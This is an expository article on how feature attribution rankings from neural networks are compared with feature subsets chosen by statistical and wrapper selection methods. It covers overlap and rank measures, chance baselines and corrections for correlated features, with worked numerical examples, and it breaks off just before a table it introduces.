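# Comparing a neural network's attribution rankings with features chosen by a separate selection method

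## The two lists of features and how each is made

Feature attribution and feature selection are two ways to find out which input variables matter in a prediction problem. An attribution method takes a trained model and scores each input feature, such as a gene's activity or a patient's age, by how much it contributed to the model's output. A selection method picks a subset of features to keep, often before the final model is trained. Researchers who train neural networks on tables of data often run one of each and check how far the results agree.

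Bontonou, Haget and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative analysis of gene expression profiling by statistical and machine learning approaches*, made this comparison with cancer data. One of their data sets holds 1,384 breast tissue samples, 1,092 from tumours and 292 healthy, with the activity of 14,373 genes measured in each. They trained a small neural network to tell tumour from healthy tissue, and it reached 99.4% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies within each class) on samples held back from training. They then scored every gene with an attribution method and ranked the genes by score. Separately, without using the network, they ranked the same genes by p-value from DESeq2, a statistical test that biologists use to find genes whose activity differs between two conditions. The comparison is a count of the genes in the top ten of both rankings.

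Researchers use that count for different purposes. Yap, Johnston and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying explainability of a deep learning tissue classifier trained on RNA-seq data*, wanted to test the attribution method itself, and used a standard gene test as the yardstick. Bontonou and colleagues wanted to know whether neural networks add anything to what statistics already shows about the biology. Islam, Datta and Akhter (2026), in *Leakage-Safe Precision-Aware Dual-Branch FT-Transformer*, wanted reassurance about a network they had trained on a large US health survey to predict heart disease. They took agreement with one-variable tests as a sign that the network relies on clinically meaningful variables, and disagreement as a sign that it has learned interactions which such tests cannot detect. Under that interpretation, neither result counts against the model, so it is important to look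 closely at how people make each list.

A selector is a procedure, such as DESeq2, that picks features separately from the attribution method. The features it keeps are the selected subset. The overlap is the features in both the selected subset and the top of the network's ranking.

### Scoring the features on one example

The network's output on an example $x$ with $d$ features is $f(x)$, which could be its score for "tumour". An attribution score $\phi_i$ represents how much feature $i$ contributed to that one output, relative to a reference input $x'$. The analyst has to supply $x'$, a set of values that stands for "no information", because a network cannot leave an input blank. Most methods then divide the difference $f(x) - f(x')$ among the features.

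The obvious way to score a feature is to take the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as the feature changes. It fails wherever the output has gone flat. Take a network with one input whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 after that. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input is plainly the reason that the output is 1. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used this example to motivate integrated gradients, which collects gradients along the whole straight line from the reference to the input:

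$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ runs from 0 (the reference) to 1 (the actual example). In the one-input case with a reference of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the rest. Its average is therefore one half, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the change in the output. In general, the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. Software approximates the integral with a sum over a few dozen points. *RGE-GCN* (2025), which describes a gene-elimination procedure built on integrated gradients, uses 50 steps.

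Shapley-value attribution comes from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint payoff among players. The features are the players. Let them arrive one at a time in random order, record how much the output moves when feature $i$ arrives, and average over all orders. As a formula, with $N$ the set of all features and $S$ any set of features that arrived before $i$,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

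The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ precede $i$. The quantity $v(S)$ is the model's output "when only the features in $S$ are known", and most of the difficulty is in defining that output. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, defines it as the model's expected output given the known values. Software usually fills in the absent features from other rows of the data, runs the network on the result and averages the outputs, which treats the absent features as independent of the known ones. The alternative is to draw only values that are consistent with the known ones. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) notes that the two versions agree only when the features are independent, so on correlated data two analysts can report different numbers as "SHAP values".

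Exact computation needs $v$ for all $2^d$ subsets, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features. Several methods approximate the scores for larger sets. Kernel SHAP samples subsets and estimates the scores by weighted linear regression. Gradient SHAP averages integrated-gradient terms over many references drawn from the data. Deep SHAP builds on DeepLIFT, an older method that runs the network on both the example and the reference, measures how much each internal unit's activation differs between them, and passes those differences back layer by layer to the inputs. DeepLIFT scores also add up to $f(x) - f(x')$.

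Feature ablation, the simplest of the methods, sets one feature at a time to its reference value, leaves the others unchanged, and records the change in the output. It needs only one extra run of the network per feature, but the scores need not sum to any particular value, and a feature can score close to zero if the network can get the same information from another feature.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree even on a very simple model. Sundararajan and colleagues take the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with reference $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 3)$. Along the straight line from the reference to the input, $x_1$ is always the smaller value, so integrated gradients gives $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0. Shapley values average over the two orders in which the features can be changed from their reference values to their input values. The feature changed second raises the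 output from 0 to 1, so each feature scores one half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two results "somewhat subjective".

The choice of reference matters as much as the choice of method. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the product $x_1 x_2$ at the point $(1, 1)$. From a reference of $(0, 0)$, integrated gradients gives each feature one half. From $(1, 0)$, it gives the first feature 0 and the second 1, because only the second has changed. Both results are correct, but they measure changes from different references. Common references include all zeros, the average of the data, and a sample of real rows. *RGE-GCN* uses zeros to represent the absence of any gene activity. On standardised data, where every feature has a mean of zero, a vector of zeros represents the average patient instead. Bontonou and colleagues chose the reference to suit the question. To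 explain a prediction of "tumour", they used the average healthy sample from the training data, so a gene's score describes what separates this tumour from typical healthy tissue. To explain predictions among 33 tumour types, they used the average of all training samples.

### From scores to a ranking

All of this gives one row of scores per example. To get a single list, analysts average over many examples. The usual summary is the mean absolute value, which Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *φ-Table*, write for $m$ examples as

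$$I_j = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} |\phi_{ij}|$$

where $\phi_{ij}$ is the score of feature $j$ on example $i$. Sorting the features by $I_j$ gives the global ranking, and the first $k$ of them make up the top-$k$ set.

Taking absolute values before averaging is a real decision. Suppose a network has three features, A, B and C, and four patients get these scores:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
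| Patient 1 | +0.8 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| Patient 2 | −0.8 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| Patient 3 | +0.1 | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| Patient 4 | −0.1 | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| Signed mean | 0.00 | +0.35 | −0.10 |
| Mean absolute value | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Mean after normalising each patient | 0.417 | 0.458 | 0.125 |

Averaging the signed scores ranks A last, behind B and C, because A's positive and negative scores cancel. Averaging the absolute values ranks A first because it moves individual predictions the most, up for some patients and down for others.

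Signed scores can average to zero over the whole data set even for features with large effects. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that the SHAP score of feature $j$ is its weight times $x_j$ minus the mean of $x_j$. Averaged over the same data used to compute the mean, this score is zero for every feature, whatever its weight. A signed average is informative only within some subgroup. *Transformation of Biological Networks into Images via Semantic Cartography* (2025) averages within one class at a time to see which genes push a prediction towards that class and which push it away. For an overall ranking, averaging absolute values is safer, but it loses the direction of each feature's effect. Kim and colleagues prove that a feature can have a high mean absolute score and no overall direction, for instance when unusually high and low values both raise the output.

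Patients 1 and 2 have large scores overall, so they dominate a plain average. The last row of the table shows the result if the analyst first divides each patient's scores by the sum of their absolute values. Every patient then counts equally, and B overtakes A. Bontonou and colleagues normalise similarly, dividing by the Euclidean length of the score vector (the square root of the sum of squares), which also puts B first on these numbers. The same twelve scores can therefore give three different rankings, even if the scores themselves are right.

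With more than two classes, the scores also have to be combined across classes, because the network has one output per class and every feature gets a score for each. Bontonou and colleagues compute a ranking score within each class and then average over classes, so a rare tumour type counts as much as a common one. *RGE-GCN* adds up the absolute scores over all the outputs. Yap and colleagues, whose network sorted samples into 47 tissue types, kept only the score for the correct tissue and took the median over correctly classified samples in each tissue. They then pooled the top 103 genes from every tissue, which gave 4,841 entries but only 2,423 different genes because many genes rank high in several tissues. The pooled set favours genes that distinguish one particular tissue and could miss a gene that is moderately useful in all of them.

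The examples can come from the training data, which Bontonou and colleagues used, or from held-out data, from which Yap and colleagues used 2,350 samples. Scores on training examples reflect what the network fitted, including any noise it memorised, while scores on held-out examples reflect what it relies on to generalise. There are usually fewer held-out examples, though. Both groups dropped the examples that the network got wrong. *Feature Importance Estimation with Self-Attention Networks* (Škrlj, Džeroski and colleagues, 2020), which averages a network's internal attention weights instead of attribution scores, justifies this filtering on the grounds that correctly predicted examples should carry less noise, which matters most when examples are few and the model is mediocre. However, the resulting ranking cannot show which features lead the network into its mistakes.

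### How selectors choose features

A selector may return a yes or no for each feature, which Škrlj and colleagues call feature selection, or a score for each feature, which they call feature ranking. Turning a ranking into a selection requires a cutoff, and most published comparisons keep the $k$ highest-scoring features. Textbooks sort selectors into filters, wrappers and embedded methods by how much they involve a predictive model.

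A filter scores features by their statistical relation to the target, without any predictive model. The t-test is the classic case for two classes. For each feature it divides the difference between the class means by the uncertainty in that difference:

$$t_j = \frac{\bar{x}_{j,1} - \bar{x}_{j,2}}{\sqrt{s_{j,1}^2/n_1 + s_{j,2}^2/n_2}}$$

with $\bar{x}$, $s^2$ and $n$ the mean, variance and number of examples in each class. DESeq2 and a similar program, edgeR, do a related job with statistical models suited to gene counts. On a large data set the usual significance threshold may select almost nothing out. In the breast data, Bontonou and colleagues found that around 90% of the genes differed significantly between tumour and healthy tissue even after correction for multiple testing. A "significant" subset would run to some 13,000 genes, so for a comparison with a top ten they had to rank by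 p-value and cut.

A t-test registers only differences in means. If disease goes with both very high and very low values of some feature, the means can coincide and the test finds nothing. Mutual information, which *MINERVA* (2025) lists among the widely used filter scores, does not have this gap. It measures how far the joint distribution of feature and target departs from what independence would give:

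$$I(X_j; Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Mutual information is zero only when feature and target are independent, but it scores each feature separately. Suppose the target is 1 exactly when two random binary features differ. Each feature alone has zero mutual information with the target, even though the two together determine it. Škrlj and colleagues call this shortcoming of filters "myopia".

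Scoring features singly also fills the list with near-copies, since ten genes that rise and fall together all get similar scores. Minimum redundancy maximum relevance, or mRMR, is a filter that corrects for this. It builds the subset $S$ step by step, each time adding the feature with the largest value of

$$I(X_j; Y) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{X_i \in S} I(X_j; X_i)$$

The subtracted term is the average mutual information with the features already chosen, so a copy of a chosen gene pays a heavy penalty.

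A wrapper searches through subsets of features by training a model on each one it tries and comparing performance. It therefore optimises the accuracy of one particular kind of model. With $d$ features there are $2^d$ subsets, too many to try, and wrappers differ mainly in how they narrow the search. Recursive feature elimination trains a model on all the features, drops the one with the least weight, retrains, and repeats. *Machine learning model for detecting masked hypertension in young adults* applies this method with a linear classifier to 335 variables from 1,042 people. A genetic search codes each subset as a string of zeros and ones, trains a model on each subset in a starting population, keeps the best performers, recombines their strings with a few random flips, and repeats.

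Boruta usually counts as a wrapper because it is built around a model, but it aims to keep every relevant feature, even redundant ones. It adds a shuffled copy of each feature to the data. Shuffling breaks any link with the target, so any importance the model gives these "shadow" features is due to chance. Boruta trains the model many times on the real and shadow features together, and keeps the real features whose importance is reliably higher than that of the best shadow feature.

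Embedded methods do the selecting as part of training. The lasso fits a linear model by minimising the prediction error plus a penalty on the weights:

$$\min_w\ \text{error}(w) + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

Because the penalty grows in proportion to each weight's size, many weights end at exactly zero. The features with non-zero weights are the selected subset, and a larger $\lambda$ gives a smaller subset. On the breast data, the model Bontonou and colleagues fitted had 206 non-zero parameters out of 14,374 and predicted slightly better than their network.

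A comparison is informative only if the selector and the network's ranking are separate, and in published work they sometimes are not. Islam and colleagues ran their statistical tests only on the 20 features that SHAP had ranked highest, so the tests could not pick out a feature that SHAP had ranked lower. The network in *Development of a machine learning-based mortality prediction model* took only lasso-selected variables as inputs, so its SHAP ranking could not include any variable that the lasso had rejected. Some versions of Boruta use mean absolute SHAP to measure importance, as in *Proteomic signatures of smoking and their associations with risk of incident diseases*. Comparing such a selector with a SHAP ranking partly compares SHAP with itself, even if the underlying models differ.

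### The smallest sufficient subset and all the relevant features

Selectors also disagree with one another, and often because they aim at different targets. The standard vocabulary comes from Ron Kohavi and George John (1997), in *Wrappers for Feature Subset Selection*. Let $Y$ be the target and $X_{-j}$ all the features except $X_j$. Feature $X_j$ is strongly relevant if removing it loses information that nothing else supplies:

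$$P(Y \mid X_j, X_{-j}) \neq P(Y \mid X_{-j})$$

for some values that can actually occur. It is weakly relevant if this fails, but there is some smaller set $S$ of the other features for which $P(Y \mid X_j, S) \neq P(Y \mid S)$. In other words, it carries information about the target, but the other features taken together already hold that information. A feature that is neither is irrelevant.

Suppose there are four genes, and the target is the sum of genes 1 and 3. Gene 2 is an exact copy of gene 1, and gene 4 is noise. Gene 3 is strongly relevant, genes 1 and 2 are only weakly relevant because either can replace the other, and gene 4 is irrelevant. Someone designing a cheap diagnostic test wants the smallest sufficient subset, which need not be unique. Here it is either genes 1 and 3 or genes 2 and 3. Someone trying to understand the disease wants every relevant feature, which here means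 genes 1, 2 and 3. This full set is always unique, but it can be very large.

In the breast data, the two goals lead to very different numbers of genes. Roughly 13,000 genes individually differ between the classes, so they meet the definition of relevance with $S$ empty. Yet Bontonou and colleagues trained the same kind of network on just its ten highest-ranked genes with no loss of accuracy.

The lasso, mRMR and most wrappers tend to select a small sufficient subset of features. Boruta is designed to find all the relevant features, and filters that score one feature at a time come close to this when the features act separately. *Machine learning early risk assessment model for acute kidney injury* applied both the lasso and Boruta to data from 3,799 critically ill children. The lasso kept 19 variables, Boruta kept 24, and 14 were in both lists. If each method had selected exactly what it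 is designed to find, Boruta's list would have included all of the lasso's variables. Five were missing, so the difference in design explains only part of the disagreement. Finite data and the choice of thresholds presumably explain the rest.

### Masking a feature and retraining without it

"Removing" a feature can mean masking it or retraining without it, and the two lists tend to use different meanings. Masking leaves the trained network unchanged and replaces the feature's value in the input, usually with the reference value. Retraining deletes the feature from the data and trains a new model on the rest.

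In the four-gene example, masking a gene and retraining without it can give opposite results. Suppose the trained network happens to add up genes 1 and 3 and gives gene 2 a weight of zero. Masking gene 1 makes this network's predictions much less accurate, but a new network trained without gene 1 uses gene 2 instead and predicts just as well. Both results are correct, because masking measures how much this particular network depends on gene 1, while retraining measures whether the other genes contain the same information.

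Attribution scores come from masking features. Ablation masks one feature at a time, and SHAP averages over masked inputs. An older Shapley calculation, which Lundberg and Lee call Shapley regression values, instead retrains the model on every subset of features. Later sampling methods avoid this retraining by filling in absent features from the data. Wrappers also rely on retraining, since they judge a subset by how well a model trained on it performs. Filters use neither masking nor retraining. They describe the data, so their results are closer to what retraining can show than to how one network behaves.

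Researchers use both operations to check a ranking. Suwa, Silveira e Silva and Grisci (2026), in *Post-Hoc Feature Selection Layer for Neural Networks Interpretability*, set the top-ranked features to zero in a trained network and found that its accuracy fell. *A deep learning model for automated assessment of neonates at risk* instead dropped clinical variables with a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.025 or less and refitted the network on the remaining 95 features. Bontonou and colleagues did both on the breast data. When they masked genes from the bottom of the ranking upwards, the trained network needed about 10% of them, around 1,400 genes, to keep its predictions undisturbed, but ten genes were enough when they retrained from scratch.

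Masking can create inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as a patient with a tumour's level of one gene and a healthy level of its near-copy, and the network's output on them may mean little. Retraining avoids such inputs but produces a different network, which may have learned a different rule, so it is weak evidence about the original one. Retraining also takes a lot of computation. *TopoSHAP* (2026) computes Shapley values both ways to see how well they correlate, and keeps this feasible by using only six groups of inputs. Even so, it trains a network from scratch on each of the 64 subsets with three random seeds under twelve settings, for a total of 2,304 training runs.

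## How overlap is measured and how much arises by chance

An attribution method ranks every feature, while many selection methods return only a set, so researchers must choose a cutoff in the ranking before counting the shared features. The count depends on that cutoff and the total number of features, as well as on any real agreement between the two methods.

### Cutting a ranking into a set

A fixed $k$, usually a round number such as 10 or 30, is easy to report, but the top ten features may account for nearly all of the attribution in one network and a small part of it in another.

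Setting $k$ to the size of the selected subset avoids an arbitrary choice of $k$. If the lasso keeps 206 genes, the comparison uses the network's top 206. Having two sets of the same size also simplifies the arithmetic below. However, the selector's tuning then determines how far down the network's ranking the comparison goes. If the selector keeps half of all the features, the network's top $k$ will include many that have almost no effect on its output.

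A third rule keeps just enough features to cover a chosen share $\tau$ of the total attribution. Conti, Daka and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence*, apply it to explanations of single predictions, but it works equally well on a global ranking. With $I_{(i)}$ the $i$-th largest mean absolute score,

$$k^* = \min\Big\{k : \sum_{i=1}^{k} I_{(i)} \ge \tau \sum_{i=1}^{d} I_{(i)}\Big\}$$

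Features A, B and C in the earlier table had mean absolute scores of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.10, which are 50%, 39% and 11% of the total. An 80% threshold keeps A and B, and a 90% threshold keeps all three because A and B together reach only 88.9%. A slight change in the scores could push A and B past 90%, and C would then be dropped. Conti and colleagues prove that $k^*$ rarely changes between runs if the running total exceeds $\tau$ by a large margin relative to the variability of the scores.

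Overschie (2021) mentions one cruder rule in *A Novel Evaluation Methodology for Supervised Feature Ranking Algorithms*, which is to drop every feature that scores below the mean. The mean here is 0.30, so this rule again leaves A and B.

Whatever the rule, a result at a single $k$ can mislead. *Automated Data Engineering and Feature Selection for the Case Study of Warpage* (2026), which deals with defects in 3D printing, compares a SHAP ranking with a mutual information ranking. The two share no features at $k = 5$, and the shared percentage grows as $k$ increases, which the paper describes as increasing agreement. But some increase is inevitable, because both sets contain every feature once $k$ reaches the total number of features.

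### Measures for sets and measures for rankings

Let the top-$k$ set have $a$ features and the selected subset have $b$, with $r$ features in common. The simplest measures of overlap are $r/a$, the share of the top-$k$ set that is also in the selected subset, and $r/b$, the share of the selected subset that is also in the top-$k$ set. If a top-30 set and a subset of 60 have 15 features in common, $r/a$ is 50% and $r/b$ is 25%. An overlap percentage is therefore hard to interpret without its denominator.

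Both shares can be misleading. $r/a$ does not account for the size of the selected subset, so a selector that keeps every feature gets 100%. When the subset is the larger set, $r/b$ cannot exceed $a/b$. This maximum is 50% in the example, so 25% is half of the highest possible value.

The Jaccard index divides the shared features by all the features that appear in either set:

$$J = \frac{r}{a + b - r}$$

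In the example, the Jaccard index is 15/75, or 0.20. It treats the two sets alike, so there is no need to choose which set's size to use as the denominator, but a low value may mean that the sets contain different features or only that they differ in size. If the sets are the same size and share a proportion $s$ of their features, then $J = s/(2-s)$, which adds no information to $s$ and is lower than $s$ when the overlap is partial. The index also changes in large steps when $k$ is small. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) notes that the Jaccard distance ($1 - J$) between two top-3 sets can take only four values. The corresponding indices are 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so replacing one feature in one of two identical sets lowers the index from 1 to 0.5.

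*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) calls the shared fraction of two top-$k$ sets "feature agreement" and defines three stricter versions. Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists, sign agreement only if its attribution has the same sign in both, and signed rank agreement only if both conditions hold. The stricter versions suit comparisons between two explanations, but a subset from a genetic search has neither positions nor signs, so only feature agreement applies to it.

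All of the set measures ignore order within the set. They also ignore near misses, because a feature at position $k+1$ counts the same as the one in last place. If the selector gives a ranking too, as most filters do, a rank correlation uses the full order. Spearman's coefficient for $d$ features, with $q_i$ and $q'_i$ the two ranks of feature $i$, is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{d} (q_i - q'_i)^2}{d(d^2-1)}$$

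The rank correlation $\rho$ runs from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. Its weakness is that a disagreement at the bottom counts as much as one at the top, as Alaiz-Rodríguez and Parnell (2024) point out in *An Information Theoretic Approach to Quantify the Stability of Feature Selection*. Swapping the first and second genes changes $\rho$ exactly as much as swapping the last two. With thousands of genes, most of the coefficient reflects the order of features that hardly matter to either method. On one synthetic test, the top-2 overlap was perfect while the rank correlation was close to zero.

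Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, designed rank-biased overlap to give more weight to the top. They had search engines in mind, whose result lists are incomplete and only partly share their contents. Let $A_h$ be the proportion of features that the two top-$h$ sets share. Rank-biased overlap is a weighted average of these proportions over all depths $h$:

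$$\mathrm{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{h=1}^{\infty} p^{\,h-1} A_h$$

The persistence $p$ lies between 0 and 1. A small $p$ puts nearly all the weight on the first few positions, and a larger $p$ spreads it further down the ranking.

An example from Kuncheva (2007), in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, shows how much $p$ matters. It has two hypothetical rankings of ten features:

- First ranking: 9, 7, 2, 1, 3, 10, 8, 4, 5, 6
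- Second ranking: 3, 7, 9, 10, 2, 4, 8, 6, 1, 5

Kuncheva was considering two runs of one selector, but the same arithmetic applies to a network's ranking and a filter's. The Spearman correlation is 0.62. The shared proportions at depths 1 to 5 are 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2 and 4/5. With $p = 0.5$, rank-biased overlap is 0.29, because the rankings put different features first and depth 1 carries half the weight. With $p = 0.9$, it is 0.75. Much of the higher figure arises because both lists contain the same ten features. They therefore agree completely from depth ten onwards, and the depths beyond ten carry 35% of the weight. Two random orderings of ten features would average 0.65 with $p = 0.9$ and 0.20 with $p = 0.5$.

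Ties can also distort overlap scores. All the features that a lasso rejects are tied at zero, and in an unranked subset the selected features are all tied with each other, as are the rest. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, show that breaking ties by an arbitrary label such as a document's ID inflates the score, because the tied items then appear in the same order in both lists. Sorting tied features by column number would have the same effect. Corsi and Urbano derive a version of rank-biased overlap that averages over every possible order of the tied items, and another that also corrects for the information lost to ties.

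### How much overlap chance produces

Take the top-$k$ set as given and draw $b$ of the $d$ features at random, each equally likely. Any one member of the top-$k$ set is in the draw with probability $b/d$. There are $a$ such members, so the expected number of shared features is

$$E[r] = \frac{ab}{d}$$

The number itself follows the hypergeometric distribution, the same one that describes how many aces turn up in a hand of cards:

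$$P(r) = \binom{a}{r}\binom{d-a}{b-r}\Big/\binom{d}{b}$$

To get the variance, write $r$ as a sum of $a$ indicators, each equal to 1 if that feature is in the draw. With $q = b/d$, each indicator has variance $q(1-q)$. The indicators are not independent, because every feature in the draw takes up a place that another could have had. The covariance between any two is $-q(1-q)/(d-1)$. Adding the $a$ variances and the $a(a-1)$ covariances gives

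$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = a\,\frac{b}{d}\Big(1-\frac{b}{d}\Big)\frac{d-a}{d-1}$$

The same number of shared features can therefore be far above chance in one study and close to it in another. Bontonou and colleagues compared two top tens among 14,373 genes, for which the expected overlap is 100/14,373, or 0.007 genes. Random choice would produce at least one shared gene about 0.7% of the time and two or more about once in 50,000 comparisons. In the earlier example, a top 30 and a subset of 60 shared 15 features. If the data set had 131 features, the expected overlap would be 13.7 with a standard deviation of 2.4, so sharing 15 would not be unusual.

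Exceeding $ab/d$ is still a low standard, because the formula treats all features as equally likely to be chosen, and real data sets often include columns that no sensible method would pick. Suppose 31 of the 131 features are almost constant and both methods discard them. Two random selections of the same sizes from the other 100 would share 18 features on average, so an overlap of 18 would show only that both methods exclude the almost constant features.

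Other measures have chance levels too. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) gives the Jaccard index expected for two random sets of size $k$ among $N$ features as

$$J_{\text{chance}} = \frac{k}{2N-k}$$

The formula closely approximates the expected Jaccard index by using the expected overlap in place of the observed one. For two top-30 sets among 131 features, it gives 0.13. The paper divides the observed index by this value and calls the ratio "lift". A lift of 1 is chance level, but the highest possible lift depends on $k$ and $N$, which makes lifts hard to compare across studies. Identical top-30 sets among 131 features have a lift of 7.7, while identical top-10 sets among 14,373 genes have a lift of nearly 2,900.

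### Correcting for chance

Kuncheva proposed a general form that fixes both ends of the scale:

$$\frac{\text{observed } r - \text{expected } r}{\text{maximum } r - \text{expected } r}$$

It equals 1 when the overlap is as large as possible and averages 0 under random selection. If both sets have size $k$, the expected overlap is $k^2/d$ and the maximum is $k$, so

$$\frac{r - k^2/d}{k - k^2/d} = \frac{rd - k^2}{k(d-k)}$$

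This is Kuncheva's index. Applied to the two rankings of ten features above, it gives:

| $k$ | Shared features | Share of the top-$k$ set | Jaccard index | Expected by chance | Kuncheva's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 1.6 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 2.5 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 6.4 | 0.38 |
| 9 | 8 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 8.1 | −0.11 |

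The uncorrected measures are highest at $k = 9$, but the overlap of eight features there is the lowest possible for two sets of nine chosen from ten, so the corrected index is negative. The corrected index also drops sharply between $k = 3$ and $k = 4$ and recovers at $k = 5$, which is a good reason to report several cutoffs.

Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, turned these considerations into five requirements for a measure. They were studying stability, meaning how much a selector's output varies when the data vary, so their measures apply to a whole collection of sets. The measure must be defined for any collection, including one with sets of different sizes. It must rise as the sets share more features on average. Its upper and lower limits must not depend on how many features exist or how many the selector keeps. It must reach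 its maximum if, and only if, all the sets are identical. Its expected value under random selection must be constant. None of the 15 published measures they checked met all five requirements. The Jaccard index meets all but the last.

Nogueira and colleagues then built a measure to satisfy the whole list. It reduces to Kuncheva's index when all the sets are the same size. For two sets of different sizes, it equals Kuncheva's formula with $k$ replaced by the average size. That puts the chance baseline slightly too high, because the square of the average size is larger than $ab$. For example, a random pair of sets with 30 and 60 features among 131 scores about −0.06 on average instead of 0. The bias shrinks with more sets, but for comparing one ranking with one subset, using $ab/d$ directly as the baseline is simpler.

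When the two sets differ in size, the analyst must also choose which maximum overlap to use in the index. The largest possible overlap is the size of the smaller set. Bommert and Rahnenführer (2020), in *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features*, advise against using it, because the index then reaches 1 whenever one set lies inside the other. They use $\sqrt{ab}$ instead, which $r$ can reach only if the sets are identical. If all of the top 30 lie inside a subset of 60 among 131 features, the index is 1 with the smaller size as the maximum and 0.57 with $\sqrt{ab}$. Their choice is surely right for measuring a selector's stability, but the smaller size seems better for comparing a top-30 set with a subset that was always going to be larger. The analyst chose the number 30, and a subset containing all 30 features could not overlap any more with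 the top-30 set.

Nogueira and colleagues use a scale from research on agreement between raters, in which values below 0.40 are poor and values above 0.75 are excellent. They meant it for repeated runs of one selector. Two methods with different aims could score well below 0.75 even if both work correctly.

### Partial credit for correlated features

Every measure so far treats two near-identical genes as different. If the network's ranking has one and the selected subset has the other, the pair adds nothing to the overlap, although the two genes carry nearly the same information. *Faking feature importance* (2022) raises this problem for rank-biased overlap, where a swap between two highly correlated variables lowers the score even though little has changed.

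Bommert and Rahnenführer add credit for exchangeable features. The analyst sets the similarity threshold, which in their work is an absolute correlation of 0.9. Their recommended version, SMA-Count, counts the features found only in the first set that have a similar partner among those found only in the second. It then counts in the other direction and adds the smaller count to $r$.

They test their measures on seven artificial features in three groups of near-copies: features 1, 2 and 3, features 4 and 5, and features 6 and 7. Suppose the network's top three are 1, 4 and 6 and the selector keeps 2, 5 and 6. The two sets share only feature 6. By chance they would share 9/7, or about 1.29, features on average, so Kuncheva's index is −0.17. The adjusted count also includes matches between near-copies, here 1 with 2 and 4 with 5, so it is 3 out of 3 and the corrected score is 1.

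If the selector keeps features 2, 3 and 6 instead, feature 6 is still the only one in both sets, and Kuncheva's index is still −0.17. The selector's two unshared features, 2 and 3, both have feature 1 as a partner, but feature 1 is the network's only unshared feature with a partner. The smaller count is 1, and adding it to the one shared feature gives an adjusted count of 2. Using the smaller count prevents a single gene in one list from adding a match for every copy of it in the other.

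Partial credit also raises the overlap expected by chance. In this example the adjusted count is 2 out of 3, but the average over all possible pairs of three-feature sets is 1.98. The corrected score is therefore only 0.02, which is close to chance. No general formula gives the chance level because it depends on which features resemble one another. Bommert and Rahnenführer estimate it on real data by drawing 10,000 random pairs of sets of the right sizes and averaging their adjusted counts.

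The adjusted and unadjusted measures differ strongly in their artificial seven-feature example, but less on four real data sets, where a smaller share of the features are similar. Gene data should be closer to the artificial example, because whole groups of genes rise and fall together. Nogueira and colleagues left redundant features to future work, and three of them took up the problem in *On the Stability of Feature Selection in the Presence of Feature Correlations* (Sechidis, Papangelou and colleagues, 2019).

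Adjusting for correlated features can change which method looks best. *MCIR* (2026), which introduces an attribution method for dependent features, measures how well several methods reproduce their own top 30 features when given only part of the data. On 20% subsamples, the new method has an exact Jaccard index of 0.585, lower than SHAP (0.644) and two other methods. When the paper counts groups of correlated features instead of individual ones, the new method comes first with 0.641. It also leads at 40%, but not at 60%. The paper notes that a high correlation does not make two features functionally or causally equivalent. A network may use only one of them, so partial credit is more appropriate for comparing the information in the lists than for determining which features a particular network uses.

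### A worked case with 131 survey features

*An Integrated Machine Learning Framework for Multi-Disease Prediction with Feature Selection* (Lee, Rakhmatov and colleagues, 2026) reports enough detail to compare an overlap with its chance level. Its models are all tree-based (decision trees, random forests and XGBoost), not neural networks, but overlap is calculated the same way for any model.

The data come from a Korean survey of ageing, with 131 features for each of 4,529 people and labels for twelve chronic conditions such as hypertension and dementia. Lee and colleagues repeated the whole analysis on five random splits of the data. In each split, they trained models on all but 906 people and computed SHAP scores on those 906. They kept the top 30 features in the global ranking.

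They also ran two wrappers on the training portion, a genetic search and particle swarm optimisation. The genetic search used 100 candidate subsets over 100 generations. In particle swarm optimisation, 100 candidate subsets move step by step towards the best solutions that they and the rest of the swarm have found. Both searches compared subsets on a separate validation set, with no penalty for keeping too many features, and kept 49 to 77 of the 131 features across the runs.

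Lee and colleagues report that the top 30 and the selected subset shared 14.0 to 16.8 features on average. That is 46.7% to 56.0% of the top 30, or 20.9% to 27.7% of the selected subset. They do not give a chance level. The chance and corrected figures in the next table are new calculations that apply $ab/d$ to their mean subset sizes and use 30 as the maximum overlap.

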